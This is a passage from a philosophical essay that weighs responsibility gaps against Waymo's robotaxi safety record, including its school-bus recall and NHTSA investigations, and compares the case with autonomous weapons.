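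The reply is now hard to dispute for injuries, but Zipper's caution is still right for deaths. Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven far enough to show a statistically significant difference in fatal crashes, and it publishes no separate figure for them. If, for illustration, human drivers on the same streets had one fatal crash per 100 million miles, they would have had about three over Waymo's whole mileage, and chance alone could easily make that one or six. Koopman made this point in *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, when Waymo was giving about 50,000 paid rides a week. He estimated that at that rate Waymo might need 20 years without a death to show that it was no worse than the average American driver.

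Fewer serious injuries probably mean fewer deaths, since many of the same collisions cause both. Waymo has also simulated its software in reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. But a company's simulation is weaker evidence than miles on the road, and a machine that rarely injures anyone might still occasionally make a fatal mistake.

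Real deaths can also be hard to interpret. In August 2026 a car in Dallas hit a man and caused him to hit a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to police cited in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). A comparison that ignores fault would count this as a fatal Waymo crash.

### The stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights to let children on or off. In autumn 2025 Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted, attributes the failures to software released in August with a new method of predicting what other road users would do. Engineers had designed the cars to keep out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. With the new software, some cars stopped for a school bus, calculated that they were blocking it,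 and drove on while its lights were still flashing.

Waymo identified the problem in October and updated all the affected cars by 17 November. In December it issued a formal recall covering 3,067 vehicles. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

The update did not end the violations. In Austin, the school district documented 19, including one in which a car drove on while a student was crossing the street, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Schools in Atlanta recorded six. In November 2026, NHTSA began investigating whether the update was adequate, because most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had installed the update. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026).

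One of the later violations followed a mistake by a human remote assistant. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, describes an empty Waymo that stopped for a bus in Austin on 12 January. The car sent an assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five human drivers also passed the bus while its signals were on.

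Eleven days later a Waymo hit a nine-year-old child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. NHTSA opened a separate investigation.

These events matter for responsibility, although they do not invalidate the crash figures, which already include any injuries the cars caused up to June. The first violation may have surprised Waymo's engineers. But by the time the school district had sent a list of 19 violations, the company knew what its cars might do near a school bus, and it could not have claimed ignorance if one of them had then hit a child.

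### Fewer injuries or more people to blame

Suppose a city council must decide whether to let robotaxis take over 100 million miles of driving. It expects 21 serious crashes if it refuses and one if it agrees, and nobody would deserve blame for the one crash under robotaxis. Under a strict reading of the deployment constraint, the council must still refuse.

Human drivers also have accidents that are nobody's fault, which makes the constraint look even worse. A driver may have a first, unforeseeable seizure, or a child may run out from behind a van. If just 3 of the 21 crashes are of this kind, refusing the robotaxis triples the number of serious crashes for which nobody is to blame, which the constraint is meant to prevent.

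A defender can reply that even a faultless human driver is answerable and can face the victim's family. That difference is real but smaller than it sounds, because the robotaxi company can also explain what happened, often in more detail than a driver who remembers little of the crash, and the company or an insurer can pay compensation. The family may not have a person to punish, which many people want. But it is difficult to believe that 20 more families should lose someone so that most of the families can have a person to punish.

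### A just level of risk

Simpson and Müller defended the use of some autonomous weapons in 2016. By their reasoning, a single robotaxi crash could be accepted as nobody's fault if the robotaxi met a just standard of risk, as it would be if a properly built bridge collapsed.

This moves responsibility to an earlier decision more than it removes it. The company is at fault if it fails to meet the standard, and the government is at fault if it set the standard too low. The people who set the standard can explain their reasons before anyone is hurt.

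A just standard must also be fair to each person, so a low average injury rate is not enough. A robotaxi that protected its passengers by endangering pedestrians might reduce total injuries and still be unfair to people who never chose to ride in one. Waymo's figures are reassuring about pedestrians, because crashes that injure them fell by 93 per cent, more than injury crashes in general. The figures are less reassuring about children getting off school buses, who are too few to affect the average. Five human drivers also passed the bus in Austin, so the children may not have been worse off with Waymo, but nobody has published a comparison.

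### Königs's two challenges

In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, Königs (2022) asks critics of autonomous machines to show that responsibility gaps occur and that they are bad. He counts a case as a gap only if the machine's autonomy is the reason nobody can justly be blamed.

Like Oimann, he holds that careless people are still to blame, so a gap can arise only when everyone took proper care. He then asks critics to name careful conduct that would be blameworthy if an ordinary machine caused the harm but is blameless when an autonomous machine causes it.

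If Waymo tests its software thoroughly and a car still kills a pedestrian in a way that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, nobody is to blame. The same would be true if a carefully made brake had failed, so the car's autonomy does not seem to have excused anyone. This is an accident by Königs's definition, not a responsibility gap.

Matthias could answer that engineers know how brakes fail, whereas a machine that learns can fail in ways its makers never considered. The school-bus defect partly supports him, because a change to how the software predicted movement affected the cars in a way Waymo apparently did not expect. Still, stopped school buses are common on American roads, and Waymo could probably have found the defect by testing the new software around one.

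Königs considers two reasons for thinking that responsibility gaps are bad. One is Sparrow's claim that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death. The other is that people who cannot be blamed have no reason to be careful. He answers the second by arguing that careless people can still be blamed, so they have as much reason to take care as before. This holds only if outsiders can find out who was careless. Waymo publishes its mileage voluntarily, and without that figure outsiders could not tell whether a company's cars were crashing unusually often.

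### Whether a gap can be harmless

Champagne, who proposed the blank check with Tonkens, thinks the second challenge makes no sense. In *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* (2025), he argues that a hurricane far out at sea may bother nobody, but a calamity that bothers nobody is a contradiction, because being bad is part of what the word means. He argues that a responsibility gap is also bad by definition, because it is good to be able to hold people responsible and bad to be unable to. Anyone who accepts that a gap exists but doesn't mind it has, in his view, misunderstood the concept.

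Champagne may be right that a responsibility gap is bad by definition, but that doesn't tell the city council how bad it is. A wound is also bad by definition, and surgeons make wounds because the alternative is worse. Königs could accept that every gap is bad and still deny that it is very bad. Champagne himself concludes only that the gap is problematic "to some degree", and the council needs to know whether avoiding it justifies 20 serious crashes.

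Champagne also objects that Königs asks the impossible of engineers. If a robot is truly autonomous, he argues, nobody can foresee and limit what it will do, so careful engineers have no more control over its actions than careless ones. He adds that such robots are "fully avoidable", since people lived without them for almost all of history.

But Champagne means a robot with something like free will, and he says nobody has built one yet. Waymo's engineers traced their cars' behaviour to a particular software release and tried to change that behaviour, so they had some control over it, though apparently less than they thought. People also managed without robotaxis by relying on human drivers, who by Waymo's estimate have about 20 times as many serious crashes per mile.

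### Whether handing over the decision is wrong in itself

The philosopher Linda Eggert asked in 2023 whether there is something objectionable about letting a machine decide to harm someone, apart from how many people it harms. She thinks the possibility of holding someone to account has value, so if two worlds contain the same amount of harm, the one in which people can put wrongs right is better. But she doubts that anyone should prefer more harm merely because someone could answer for it, since the value of accountability comes from people's right not to be harmed.

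Eggert's other concern is what machines fail to grasp. A moral agent can recognise that a choice is a moral one and reason about it in a new situation, and cares about getting it right. A machine can follow rules that produce the same behaviour, but it does not care whether the rules are good. Eggert thinks this may be a decisive reason to keep humans in charge of sentencing criminals, but no reason to keep them in charge of sorting recycling. She leaves open exactly which decisions need a human.

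Most driving, like sorting recycling, seems to require little moral understanding. A driver protects a pedestrian by noticing her in time and braking. A drunk driver may understand that her life matters and still run her over. Driving sometimes requires a choice between one person's safety and another's, and a machine's lack of moral understanding could matter there. But such choices must be rare compared with ordinary failures of attention, and a machine that avoids a collision does not have to choose whom to hit.

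Someone injured by a robotaxi may have a different complaint. Eggert notes that the people automated cars harm will not be the same people human drivers would have harmed. A robotaxi may kill someone who would have crossed the road safely had a human been driving, and it is little comfort to her family that other people survived. The complaint deserves an answer, but it does not justify a ban, because the larger number of people human drivers would hit could make the same complaint about the ban. Nobody knows in advance who is in which group, so everyone on the street has a reason to want the lower risk.

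### Withdrawing a machine already in use

Before robotaxis had driven millions of miles, a regulator who kept them off the roads could reasonably say that nobody had shown they would help. Once they are in service, the regulator can estimate how many more crashes would happen without them. When Waymo was driving about 4 million miles a week, it calculated that it was preventing roughly one serious-injury crash every eight days. On that estimate, a three-month suspension would lead to about 11 more such crashes.

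The estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that human driving would replace the robotaxis mile for mile. Robotaxis drive some miles empty on the way to their next passenger, which a person in her own car does not, and without them some passengers would take a bus or stay at home. But the robotaxis' injury-crash rate is less than a fifth of the human rate, so they would have to drive more than five miles for every mile they replaced before they caused more of these crashes than they prevented.

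If suspending a robotaxi service leads to a death, such as a drunk driver killing someone a few months later, nobody connects the two. A pedestrian killed by a robotaxi, by contrast, becomes widely known. Teoh and colleagues observe that two crashes, one involving Uber and the other Cruise, were enough to reduce public confidence and shut down both programmes.

If a commander who sends out an unreliable weapon is answerable for the foreseeable results, so is a regulator who suspends a safer driver. A government licenses both human drivers and robotaxis, so whichever it chooses, it permits a risk it knows about. A regulator therefore can't defend removing robotaxis, as a bystander could, by saying that it doesn't hit anyone itself and that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it.

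A good average safety record doesn't entitle a company to ignore a known fault. Regulators and companies can restrict a machine without withdrawing it. According to NHTSA, after some Waymo cars drove into standing water on fast roads, the company kept its cars out of more kinds of bad weather until it could fix the software. NHTSA records in another recall that Waymo also restricted freeway driving while it worked on a fault that let cars enter closed construction zones at speed.

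Austin's school district similarly asked Waymo to stop driving while children were on their way to and from school. Topka, who runs NHTSA's defect investigations, wrote to Waymo to ask whether it had done so. The district said Waymo refused, according to techyes' *Waymo school buses probe*, which is a weak source because it is a copy of a news story.

A rough calculation suggests that agreeing to pause at school times would have added little risk. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin, and at the benchmark rate human drivers would have had between three and four serious crashes over that distance. If a tenth of those miles fell at school times, a pause throughout the whole period would have led to about a third of one extra serious crash on average. The number would have been far smaller if the pause had lasted only until the company fixed the fault. The crash record is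 therefore a weak argument against keeping the cars away from school buses for a few weeks, though it is a strong argument against banning them.

### Why weapons are different

Part of this argument does apply to weapons, which Simpson and Müller had in mind. An army that can reduce the risk to civilians has a strong reason to do so. If it could carry out the same attack with a machine that killed fewer civilians, refusing to use the machine so that a soldier could take the blame would sacrifice civilians for accountability.

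The evidence on autonomous weapons is much poorer. Waymo's record can be checked because American companies must report their self-driving cars' crashes, the police record everyone else's, and Waymo publishes how far its cars have driven. No army publishes the number of attacks its autonomous weapons have made, and often nobody can establish how many of the dead were civilians. Enemies also change their behaviour to deceive the weapons, as pedestrians do not with cars, so a good record from one month may be a poor guide to the next.

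A lower error rate may not reduce total harm if the machine is used more often. Robotaxis mostly replace journeys that people would have made anyway, but an army with a cheap and precise weapon may attack targets it would otherwise have left alone. If the weapon kills half as many civilians per attack but the army attacks three times as often, civilian deaths rise by 50 per cent.

Counting injuries is a fair way to judge a robotaxi because every injury it causes is a failure, whereas a weapon kills people when it works as intended. Sparrow demands that someone answer for each death, including lawful killings, so no improvement in accuracy can meet that demand. Eggert's concern about machines that do not understand what they are deciding also has more force for weapons, because deciding that a particular person may be killed is much more like sentencing someone than braking a car. The concern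 has less force against a system that shoots down incoming missiles, where the aim, as on the road, is to prevent a collision.
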